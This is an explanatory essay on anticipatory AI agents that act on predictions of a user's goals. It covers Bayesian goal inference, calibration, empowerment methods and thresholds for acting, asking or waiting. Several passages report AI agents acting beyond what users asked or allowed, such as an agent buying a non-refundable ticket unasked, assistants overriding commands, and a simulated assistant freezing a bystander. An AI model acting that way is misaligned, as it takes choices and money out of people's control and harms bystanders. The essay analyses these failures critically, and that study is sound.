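# When AI assistance that anticipates a person's goals starts to override them

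## What anticipatory assistance is and how it can override a person

Anticipatory assistance is help that a system gives without waiting for a request, based on its prediction of what a person wants. Suppose Ruth uses a personal agent, a program with access to her email, calendar and bank card. Her brother writes that their father turns seventy on the 14th and that he hopes she can make it. The agent reads the message, sees that her calendar is empty that weekend and that she took the Friday evening train the last two times, and books a non-refundable £84 ticket on the same train. Ruth learns of it from the ticket confirmation. She may be delighted, or she may have spent the past week working out how to tell her brother no, which the agent could not have learned from her inbox.

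Agents with these powers are on the market. OpenAI's Dots can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises booking travel as one use of its agent. Both companies describe an approval step before a purchase, so Ruth's ticket shows what could happen without one. Designers of such assistants have to decide what the assistant should infer from a person's behaviour, when it should act and when it should ask, how much control it should take, what it should do when the person disagrees, and how anyone will find out afterwards whether it helped. Most of the evidence on these questions predates the products and comes from cockpits and control rooms, office software, robots that people steer jointly with a computer, and experiments that pair people with unfamiliar AI partners.

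### Requests, delegated tasks and predictions

Ruth could have got the same ticket in other ways. If she types "book me the 18:05 on Friday", she gets assistance on request. She has chosen the train, and the system fills in small gaps such as the seat. The agent in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, from July 2025, worked this way, clicking through websites on the user's instructions. Ruth might instead tell her agent once to book the train whenever a client confirms a site visit. This is automation of a task she has handed over, in which the agent follows her rule without needing a fresh request. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the household example of a Dot with a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, which can flag a price rise and look for a better deal.

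The birthday ticket had neither a request nor a rule behind it, only a prediction.

Broad instructions blur the line between requested and anticipatory help. An agent told to "watch my internet bill" has little to guess, while one told to "help me spend less" has to guess nearly everything. Fried (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that users give a Dot a goal and set boundaries for what it can do on its own. Muse likewise turns a goal into a plan and then, in Meta's words, "advances the work on its own". An agent that cancels a gym membership to "spend less" is formally carrying out its user's instruction, but it is also predicting that she values the money more than the gym. It therefore helps to ask how much of any given action follows from what the person said and how much the system had to predict. A broader goal leaves more to predict, which makes the help more anticipatory even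 though the person did ask for something.

### Four forms of overriding

An assistant overrides a person when it lets a prediction replace a choice that the person made or would have made. Plenty of anticipatory help doesn't do this. If Ruth's agent had sent her the train time and the price, she would have spent ten seconds making the decision herself.

In the plainest form, the system acts unasked and settles something the person has not yet decided, as with Ruth's ticket. A waiter who brings "the usual" to a regular who came in wanting soup does the same thing on a smaller scale.

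Acting against a command is more serious, because the person has already shown what they want. For example, if a driver steers over the white line to give a cyclist room, a lane-keeping system that predicts drivers want to stay in their lane may pull the wheel back.

A system can also override someone without contradicting them, by leaving no room for their contribution. A parent who finishes every sentence for a child with a stammer may get the meaning right each time, but the child still hasn't spoken. An agent that drafts, polishes and sends the birthday greeting before Ruth has thought of anything to say to her father would override her in much the same way.

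Last, the help can change what the person wants. A music service plays only songs its model predicts a listener will like, and after a year the listener likes them. The prediction has come true partly because the system acted on it. This form is the hardest to catch because the person has no complaint afterwards. The train ticket could work this way too. Because the £84 is already spent, Ruth goes to the party, and by Christmas she believes she meant to go all along.

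### When the prediction is right, and when overriding is justified

Suppose Ruth would have booked exactly that train. There is a respectable argument that she has lost nothing. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that liberty "consists in doing what one desires". If so, an agent that always guessed correctly what people wanted could never infringe anyone's liberty.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, rejected that view of freedom in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). If being free meant getting what one wants, he argued, people could make themselves freer by getting rid of their desires, and a prisoner could become free by learning to like the cell. Berlin took freedom to depend on which options are open to a person, whether or not the person wants to take them. On this account Ruth did lose something, because the agent acted on her calendar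 and past trips and would have bought the same ticket even if she had privately wanted to stay at home.

On a more practical level, she also loses the chance to do things she might have done before deciding to go, such as ringing her brother or asking who else was coming. And she cannot tell the correct predictions from the mistaken ones without checking them. Even if the agent is right nineteen times in twenty, she still has to find the one wrong booking. These losses matter little when the choice is trivial, and few people would want to be consulted about which folder their phone uses for backups. But a system can predict accurately and still interfere with a person's choices.

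Overriding a person does not always wrong them. Mill's remark about liberty comes from a passage about a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill held that a bystander who has no time to warn the man may seize him and pull him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The same reasoning supports automatic emergency braking, where the prediction is close to certain, the harm is grave, and there is no time to ask. If the danger is only a possibility, Mill held that the bystander may only warn the man, unless he is a child, delirious, or too absorbed to think. Ruth's booking clearly fails this test, because missing a train is not a grave harm and there was time to ask her by text message.

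Mill's exception for the delirious points to cases of incapacity, where somebody has to predict what a person wants because asking is impossible. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled the research on this practice in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 percent of the time. An error rate of nearly a third, among people who had often known the patient for decades, is tolerable only because the alternative is no guidance from the patient at all. That justification would be weak for an AI system whose user is awake and can answer a question on her phone.

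Consent in advance is the remaining justification, and probably the most important one for consumer products. A gambler who tells his bank to refuse payments to betting sites is asking it to override a command he expects to give later. Ruth could similarly tell her agent to book family visits without checking with her. But consent covers roughly what the person had in mind when giving it. If Ruth told her agent in September to "handle my travel", that is little evidence that she consents to visiting a brother she quarrelled with in November.

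### Agency, sense of agency, skill and oversight

"Losing control" to an assistant can mean several things, which call for different remedies. Agency is a person's actual power to set their own goals and affect what happens. Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome, and it can persist without that power. An office worker who turns down a disconnected thermostat may well feel in control of the temperature. Skill is the ability to do the task competently without the system. Oversight is the ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time.

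A man who has followed satellite navigation for five years may still choose where he goes and when, feel that he is the one driving, and notice and correct the software when it picks the wrong town called Newport. But without his phone, he may be unable to find his way across the town he lives in. He has lost the skill of finding his way, while his agency, his sense of agency and his oversight are largely intact.

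A person can also lose oversight while keeping other forms of control. Suppose Ruth's agent files receipts, answers routine email and moves appointments, taking about forty small actions a day under rules that she wrote and can change at any time. She could do the work herself, and she feels in charge of it. But she stopped reading the activity log in October, so a mistake could now continue for weeks. People who only monitor a system also tend to become less ready to step in. A survey that asked Ruth how much in control she felt would not detect this loss of oversight.

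### From Lumiere to the agents of late 2026

In 1993, Microsoft's research division began Lumiere, a project to make office software infer from people's actions what help they needed. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described it in *The Lumiere Project* (1998). Their prototype, for the spreadsheet program Excel, looked for signs such as pausing after a burst of activity or browsing the menus aimlessly. It combined these signs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. The prototype offered help when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold the user could set.

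Years before most people had used a proactive assistant, the team had also run experiments in which human experts played the part of the software. The experts followed a user's work on a monitor and sent advice to the user's screen. They could often work out the user's goal. When they were wrong, users still took the advice seriously and began to try out the features it described. The experts read this as confirmation of their guess and sent more advice along the same lines. At least for the length of a session, a mistaken prediction had begun to produce the behaviour that seemed to confirm it.

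Office 97 included an anticipatory assistant, a cartoon paperclip called the Office Assistant, which most people remember as Clippy. Microsoft used Bayesian methods to interpret questions that users typed in, but it used much simpler rules for the unprompted tips and kept no lasting profile of what each user already knew. Someone who began a document with "Dear" could get an offer of help with writing a letter no matter how many letters they had written before. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. Despite its reputation, the paperclip seldom overrode anyone, though its offers distracted people. Horvitz's LookOut, a 1999 system that read email and could propose calendar entries, was a closer precursor to Ruth's agent.

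For a long time afterwards, software that guessed what people wanted had little power to act, and people mostly had to instruct the software that could. Google Now, from 2012, showed traffic and flight times on a phone unprompted but booked nothing. This split was still visible in 2025, when ChatGPT agent could operate websites at the user's request. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that worked unprompted but only did research, preparing daily updates from a user's chats, feedback and connected apps.

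OpenAI's case for Pulse is also the best general case for anticipatory help. The company argued that asking is "limited by what you know to ask for". In VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, complained that "most agents still need to be told what to do" and added that the best human assistants don't wait for a prompt. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) mentioned Clippy and cautioned that not everyone would want a proactive chatbot.

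In September 2026, two companies each released a consumer product that combined initiative with the power to act. Meta launched Muse early in the month, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, at first for individual subscribers on a $100-a-month plan. On December 2 it opened them to the $20 plan, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

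Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can make suggestions unprompted and act on a detail that its user mentioned once. Meta's examples include turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list and remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending party invitations. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, which the user can view. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a separate program called Sentinel controls Muse's internet access by allowing each action Muse proposes, blocking it or passing it to the user. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* notes that users can also adjust how proactive Muse is.

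Forlini writes that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on what access the user has granted. OpenAI limits this. A Dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools, Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*; users can write Custom Rules that require approval for an action or forbid it; and changing a password is left to the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of the intended behavior, in which a Dot does something hardly anyone would think to ask for. It notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

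Both companies let the agent gather information fairly freely and guard payments most closely. This is a sensible defence against acting unasked, and it would have stopped Ruth's ticket, but it protects less against other forms of overriding. In a demonstration that Keverenge describes, a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one and approves the order. The user consents to every step, but the Dot never offers the option of going home to cook. Other demonstrations show Dots updating presentations when plans change. Such edits spend no money, so an approval step for purchases would not stop them. An author who cares about her slides would need to have written a rule for them beforehand.

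## Inferring what the person is trying to do

Ruth's agent had to use an invitation, an empty weekend and a record of two train journeys to work out whether she wanted to go to her father's party. Goal inference means estimating, from a person's behaviour and context, how likely each of their possible goals is. Roboticists often do this with an explicit probability model. Language models usually do it without one, which makes their mistakes harder to trace, so it helps to look first at how explicit models work and where they fail.

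### From movements to goals

Suppose a man with weak hands is steering a robot arm with a joystick. There is a cup to his left and a phone to his right. To help him, a computer has to estimate which one he wants.

The designer lists the possible goals, here A and B, and gives each a prior, which is its probability before the arm has moved. Nothing favours either object, so each gets 0.5.

The computer also needs a model of how people behave when they have a goal. If the model assumed that people always make the best move, a single slip of the hand would rule out the true goal for good. Researchers therefore often assume that a person usually, but not always, chooses what serves the goal:

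P(a | g) = exp(β Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, g))

P(a | g) is the probability of action a if the goal is g, and Q(a, g) is a score for how well the action serves that goal from where the arm is now. The sum runs over every action a′ the man could have taken, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably he picks the better action. At β = 0 he moves at random, and as β grows he makes fewer mistakes.

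Suppose he can move the arm left or right at each step, and a movement towards the object he wants scores 1 while a movement away from it scores 0. With β at about 1.1, he moves towards the object with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25. A movement to the left is then three times as likely if he wants the cup as it is if he wants the phone.

Bayes' rule converts this into a probability for each goal:

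P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

After one movement to the left, the probability of the cup is 0.75 × 0.5 divided by (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5), which is 0.75. That figure becomes the prior for the next movement. A second movement to the left raises the probability to 0.90, and a third raises it to 0.96. Each movement triples the odds on the cup, from even to 3 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 27 to 1.

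The computer's estimated probability is close to 1 after three small movements, possibly well before the arm gets near the cup. How high that probability should be before the computer acts is a separate decision.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Now suppose the man wants his glasses (C), which are behind the cup. He makes the same three movements to the left. The designer never listed the glasses, so the calculation runs as before and the computer assigns a 96 percent probability to the wrong object. The calculation assumes that he wants either the cup or the phone, and his movements do not test that assumption.

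If the designer had listed all three objects with equal priors, the same movements would have given the cup and the glasses a probability of 49 percent each and the phone 2 percent. That would have been a good reason for the computer to wait or ask.

Adding a catch-all goal called "something else" is of limited help. If its prior is 10 percent and a man who wants something else is assumed to move left or right at random, three movements to the left lower its probability to 6 percent, because someone reaching for the cup is more likely to make them. The catch-all starts to help only when the movements fit neither listed object, for instance when the arm keeps moving past the cup. By then, a computer that shares control of the arm may already be pulling it back.

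*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated an assistant that tried to infer which square of a grid a person was heading for. The simulated person started in the middle of the grid, surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant considered two squares and one was the true goal, the person reached it in every trial. When neither square was the true goal, the person reached it in only 55 percent of trials, or 92 percent if they started in a corner. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and they stayed like that until the trial ran out of time.

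Listing every square on the grid did not solve the problem. From the middle, the person succeeded in 50 percent of those trials, slightly less often than with the wrong short list.

### Changed minds, exploration and habits

The simple calculation also assumes that the person's goal doesn't change. If the man moves ten steps to the left and then remembers that he is expecting a call, each step to the right divides the odds that he wants the cup by three, so he needs ten steps to bring the computer back to even odds. The more evidence the computer has collected about his old goal, the longer it takes to detect the new one. A designer can allow for a small chance that the goal changes at each step. Older evidence then counts for less, but the computer also reacts more to slips of the hand. Ruth's two train journeys are similarly outdated evidence if she has since quarrelled with her brother.

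People sometimes act before they have settled on a goal. A woman designing a poster may drag the logo from one corner to another and back again to find out what she likes. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. They point out that repeated use of "undo" can mean either confusion or careful refinement. A confused user would welcome an explanation, while one who is refining a design would probably rather be left alone. The language models they tested often mistook frustration for purposeful work.

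A system can also treat other people's behaviour as evidence about the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) reports on a system that used a language model to draw conclusions about people from their inboxes. When one person received a phishing email, the system inferred with fairly high confidence that the recipient was interested in the scam's subject. Similarly, Ruth's agent had her brother's wishes in writing but not hers.

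Habits are probably the hardest case for a personal agent, since they make up most of what it observes. The choice formula treats whatever people do often as something they value, but someone who watches videos until one in the morning may wish he didn't. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) tested how well a system can infer people's goals from observation alone. The system, Tempo, took screenshots of 14 people's computers for a week and inferred their long-term goals. One version also used their answers to twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities. Participants rated about 80 percent of the inferred goals as accurate with or without these answers, but they rated 87 percent as matching their priorities with them and 73 percent without.

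Screenshots were enough to describe what people did, and the self-description mainly helped identify what mattered to them. It also caused errors, because Tempo sometimes inferred too much from the answers. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

More screenshots would not always have revealed the person's goal. Sapkota and colleagues give the example of someone comparing rents and schools in another city. That person might want a stable home for a growing family or to get away from a place where they no longer belong, and would run the same searches either way. Tempo therefore lets people rewrite its conclusions and keeps their corrections as fixed constraints on later inferences.

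### How accurately language models infer goals

Given a screen recording, a language model can come up with a goal such as "make a progress bar" without a designer listing the possible goals first. This should help it recognize goals that a designer didn't list, but many tests of goal inference give the model a list anyway.

In one such test, Yang and colleagues showed eight models silent frames from the GUIDE recordings and asked them to pick the user's immediate goal from four options. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, was right 71.4 percent of the time. Its score fell to 65.4 percent when the test paired the true goal with each wrong option separately and the model had to choose the true goal every time. Telling the model what the user was doing and why raised its accuracy at picking the right kind of help from 55 percent with the frames alone to 83 percent.

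*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that in a test for wearable devices, people who saw recordings of a wearer's surroundings and activity picked the wearer's goal from four options correctly 93 percent of the time, while the best model did so 84 percent of the time. When models had to produce the goal themselves, they came up with relevant ones only 55 percent of the time. The two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable, but an agent like Ruth's has the harder task, because it must infer the goal without a list of options.

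Predicting exactly what someone will do next is harder still. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a model on a month of phone use by 20 people, some 1,800 hours of screen time. A second language model scored how closely each predicted sequence of actions matched what the person went on to do, and 17.1 percent of predictions scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure understates how well the model inferred people's goals, since a person can pursue one goal through many next steps. But an agent that prepares a particular next step needs to predict both the goal and the step correctly.

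How well a system anticipates needs depends heavily on its design. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) compared two systems on 200 scenarios containing 1,572 needs that the benchmark marked as predictable. The newer system, ProAct, anticipated 703 of them. An older design running on GPT-4o anticipated 32, although it had all the facts of each scenario. It proposed a task on 69.6 percent of turns, but nearly always the wrong one.

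More reasoning does not reliably make models better at inferring what a person needs. *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses records of real computer activity to test whether models can tell when a user needs help. Although this is a yes-or-no question, most of the reported accuracies were between 50 and 57 percent. In one example, a model gave the correct answer, that the user needed nothing, when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it speculated that the user might be comparing several web pages, treated this speculation as a difficulty, and concluded that the user needed information.

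In the most recent study, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses by ten models in constructed everyday scenarios. To do well, a model had to look up evidence in a person's files and apps, infer a need, and respond at the right time, doing neither too much nor too little. The annotators accepted 72.9 percent of the responses by the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.8 percent of those by Claude Opus 5.5. Of all the responses they rejected, 61.2 percent came too early or went further than the evidence supported or the user had permitted.

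### Whether the stated confidence means anything

A system that sometimes infers a person's goals incorrectly can still be safe if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the inferences it gives a 70 percent probability are true about 70 percent of the time.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* offers the most direct test of calibration for inferences about people. Eighteen participants marked 76 percent of the conclusions drawn from their email as correct, and five others marked 79 percent of those drawn from their screens as correct. The usual measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the inference was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better, and the email version scored 0.17 while the screen version scored 0.28.

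The paper describes both versions as calibrated, which seems generous. Giving every inference a probability of 50 percent would score 0.25, better than the screen version, and giving every email inference 76 percent would score 0.18. The stated confidence therefore added little information beyond the average accuracy. When it was wrong, it was usually too low, which is safer than too high.

Other research finds the reverse. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence in their actions was consistently higher than their success rate, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were underconfident on some easy question sets and became more overconfident as one estimation task got harder. Neither paper is about users'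 goals, but the second may explain the disagreement. Many of the conclusions about users were easy to draw, such as where someone works. It is much harder to infer why a person is looking at flats in another city.

Confidence can still be useful for ranking guesses. When Shaikh and colleagues kept only their model's most confident predictions, the share that matched well rose from 17.1 to 26 percent. But about three in four still did not match well, so an agent told to act whenever it was "highly confident" would mostly take wrong actions.

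### Widening the person's options instead

Some researchers go further and argue that an assistant should help without guessing the goal at all. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls several doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want door B and opens only that one. It could have opened both B and C. It would not need to open every door, because one is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as C.

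To make "more options" precise, they used empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It rests on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is the person's next few actions from the current state s, and S′ is the state they end up in. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the available actions.

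A person who can step in four directions has 0 bits of empowerment if blocks surround her, because every attempt leaves her where she is. With one block gone, she can either leave or stay, which gives 1 bit. With all four gone, her four moves lead to four different squares, which gives 2 bits. If the floor were so slippery that she slid in a random direction whatever she tried, she could still reach all four squares, but her empowerment would be 0 because her choices would not affect where she ended up.

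In the grid where goal inference failed, an assistant that maximised empowerment got the person from the middle to the goal in every trial. It took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference with a correct short list. So inferring the goal is the better method when there are few possible goals and the list is complete. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, and note that switching to empowerment would have freed the person stuck beside the block.

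They also tried the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow, so the researchers rewarded the copilot for reaching states from which random commands led to widely spread positions. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the extra reward. Although the method was designed to preserve control, players still felt they had lost some of it. Asked whether the copilot often overrode useful commands, they gave it an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale of agreement, compared with 5.35 for the other copilot, a difference that could be chance.

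Such sampling works poorly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced Empowerment via Successor Representations, a method that learns to predict future states with and without knowledge of the person's current action. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the action mattered. The method measures effective empowerment, which is the influence of what the person tends to do, whereas the original measure is the greatest influence they could have.

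Each assistant played Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook as its partner. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant scored 91, one that acted at random scored 69, one that inferred the cook's rewards scored 39, and Du and colleagues' method scored 5. The new assistant also scored highest in the two other kitchens, by smaller margins.

### An assistant that stops at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a choice to make.

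In one study, researchers took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to calculate how predictable the continuation was. They then trained a coding assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so typing it gives the programmer little influence. When the assistant types it, the programmer's next keystroke is more likely to be a real decision.

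In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.08 percent of the assistant's suggestions, against 6.18 percent of the untrained model's, and deleted fewer characters from what they had accepted. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the untrained model, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. In tests with a simulated programmer, the training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest baseline. All the tasks were competition-style puzzles, which have clearer right answers than most programming.

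This approach still relies on predicting what the programmer will type. But when the likely continuations diverge, the assistant gives control back to the programmer, whereas a goal-inferring assistant picks the most likely goal and may carry on. Under this approach, Ruth's agent would give control back to her just before buying the ticket.

### When people want fewer options

People often want to limit their own options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have reason to hinder that decision. The gambler who asks his bank to refuse payments to betting sites would have the same problem with such an assistant, because the block lowers his empowerment.

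When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in the game Lunar Lander, the copilot overrode players who were trying to land and made the craft hover instead. It hovered because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground.

The 2024 paper proves a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. Over a long enough period, higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a person's average reward. But that average is taken over goals spread evenly across all possible outcomes, and real people care about a few outcomes and not at all about most others. For someone who has already made up her mind, extra options may be worth nothing, and keeping them open can prevent her from getting what she chose.

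### What happens to other people

Both approaches consider only the person the assistant serves. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its small simulated grids, a user and a bystander each walked towards their own goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of assistant powers and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

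| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no instruction to harm anyone. In some layouts it stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

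The lowest and highest rates both occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing brought less benefit. Unlike real people, the simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office. The mechanism is easier to generalize. In the researchers' example, an assistant that reserves scarce meeting rooms to keep a manager's calendar flexible leaves fewer for everyone else.

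Another assistant tested in the same study maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective raised it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

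## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Suppose Ruth's agent has read her brother's invitation and estimates a 70 percent chance that she wants to go. It can buy the train ticket, ask her, or do nothing. The best choice depends on both that estimate and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A 70 percent chance is enough to open her calendar at the right weekend, but it may be too low to spend £84 on a non-refundable ticket.

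*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a system can decide whether to act, ask or wait. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may start an action or a dialogue. The designer gives every outcome a utility, a number that reflects how good it is for the person. For each option, the system multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected utility. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

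### Acting or staying out

If the system can't ask, there are four possible outcomes, because the person either wants the help or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Horvitz rates the utility of each from 0 to 1. Suppose buying the ticket is worth 1 if Ruth wants to go and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if she wants to go, since she can still book the train herself, and 0.8 if she doesn't, since nothing has gone wrong but she is no better off.

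If p is the probability that she wants to go, the expected utilities are:

Acting: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

Doing nothing: 0.4 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

These are equal when p is about 0.57. Above that the agent should buy the ticket, and below it the agent should stay out. The general rule for this threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, is:

p* = C / (C + B)

C is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the person doesn't want the help, here 0.8 − 0. B is how much better acting is than doing nothing when they do want it, here 1 − 0.4. The larger C is relative to B, the surer the system has to be that the person wants the help before it acts.

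The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers it.

### Adding a question

Suppose that asking Ruth is worth 0.85 if she wants to go, a little less than having the ticket, because she has to stop and answer. If she doesn't want to go, asking is worth 0.7, which is a little worse than being left alone but far better than getting an unwanted ticket. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.15p.

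| Probability that Ruth wants to go | Doing nothing | Asking | Acting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.715 | 0.10 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.805 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.835 | 0.90 | Act |

There are now two thresholds. Waiting and asking are equally good at a probability of about 0.18, and asking and acting are equally good at about 0.82. The agent should wait below 0.18, ask between the two, and act above 0.82.

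At 70 percent, then, the assistant should ask Ruth. If it couldn't ask, it should buy the ticket, given the same numbers. An assistant designed without the option to ask will therefore act on much weaker evidence, even if its calculations are perfect.

The range in which asking is best depends on how annoying the question is. If Ruth is giving a talk and a pointless question is worth only 0.5, the agent should ask only between 0.40 and 0.77. Below that range it should leave her alone, and above it the agent should act, though it is odd to commit her to a non-refundable ticket without asking just because she is busy. The calculation compares options at a single moment, but in practice the agent could wait an hour and ask then.

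All this assumes that the agent's probability is right. Suppose it estimates the chance at 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7. It calculates that acting is worth 0.90 and asking 0.835, so it buys the ticket. In fact, acting is worth 0.70 and asking 0.805. The overconfidence lowers Ruth's expected utility by about 0.1 and stops the agent from asking the question that would have exposed the mistake.

The opposite error causes a smaller loss in this example. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.7 when it is really 0.9 asks needlessly and loses 0.065. The method therefore suits agents that are a little too cautious better than agents that are overconfident in their own actions, and some of the calibration studies found such overconfidence.

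### How LookOut used the thresholds

Horvitz built the method into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It did nothing if the likelihood was below the lower threshold. If the likelihood was between the two thresholds, LookOut asked the user whether they wanted to schedule something. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for the answer. If the likelihood was above the upper threshold, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

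LookOut also waited to help until the user had probably finished reading a message. To set the delay, Horvitz's team timed how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. This time increased with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut could also fit the delay to a particular person's habits.

When LookOut couldn't tell exactly what the sender meant, it did less. If it couldn't work out a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz argued that doing less, but correctly, can still help people make progress and spares them from undoing a bad guess. Ruth's agent could likewise look up trains and leave the purchase to her.

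Users could easily turn LookOut down by closing the message or saying "not now" or "go away". If they didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, or switch to a manual mode in which a red check mark appeared on LookOut's icon whenever it would have acted. The check mark let them see how good the predictions were before relying on them, and a similar feature would be easy to add to today's agents.

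Even when its confidence was highest, though, LookOut only produced a draft, and a user who didn't want it just had to close a window. Ruth's agent can spend money and send messages, so LookOut's thresholds would be far too low for it.

### What the formula leaves out

A person may mind not being consulted even when the system guesses correctly. A designer can account for this in the mathematics, but it is easy to miss because taking an action the person wanted looks like a complete success.

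Suppose that not being consulted about her father's birthday lowers the value of a correct purchase to Ruth from 1 to 0.9. The probability of being correct at which the agent may act without asking then rises from 0.82 to 0.93. If the value falls by 0.15 instead, the agent must be certain, because Ruth loses as much by not being asked as she saves by not having to answer. She presumably loses nothing if she isn't asked which folder her phone should use for backups, so the original threshold still applies there.

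The formula also treats each decision separately, although mistakes and interruptions add up. Suppose an agent takes forty small actions a day, each with a 90 percent chance of being what Ruth wants. Each action is worth taking on its own, but together they leave her with about four mistakes to find among the forty. One question may be a trivial interruption, but Ruth would mind the fortieth more than the first.

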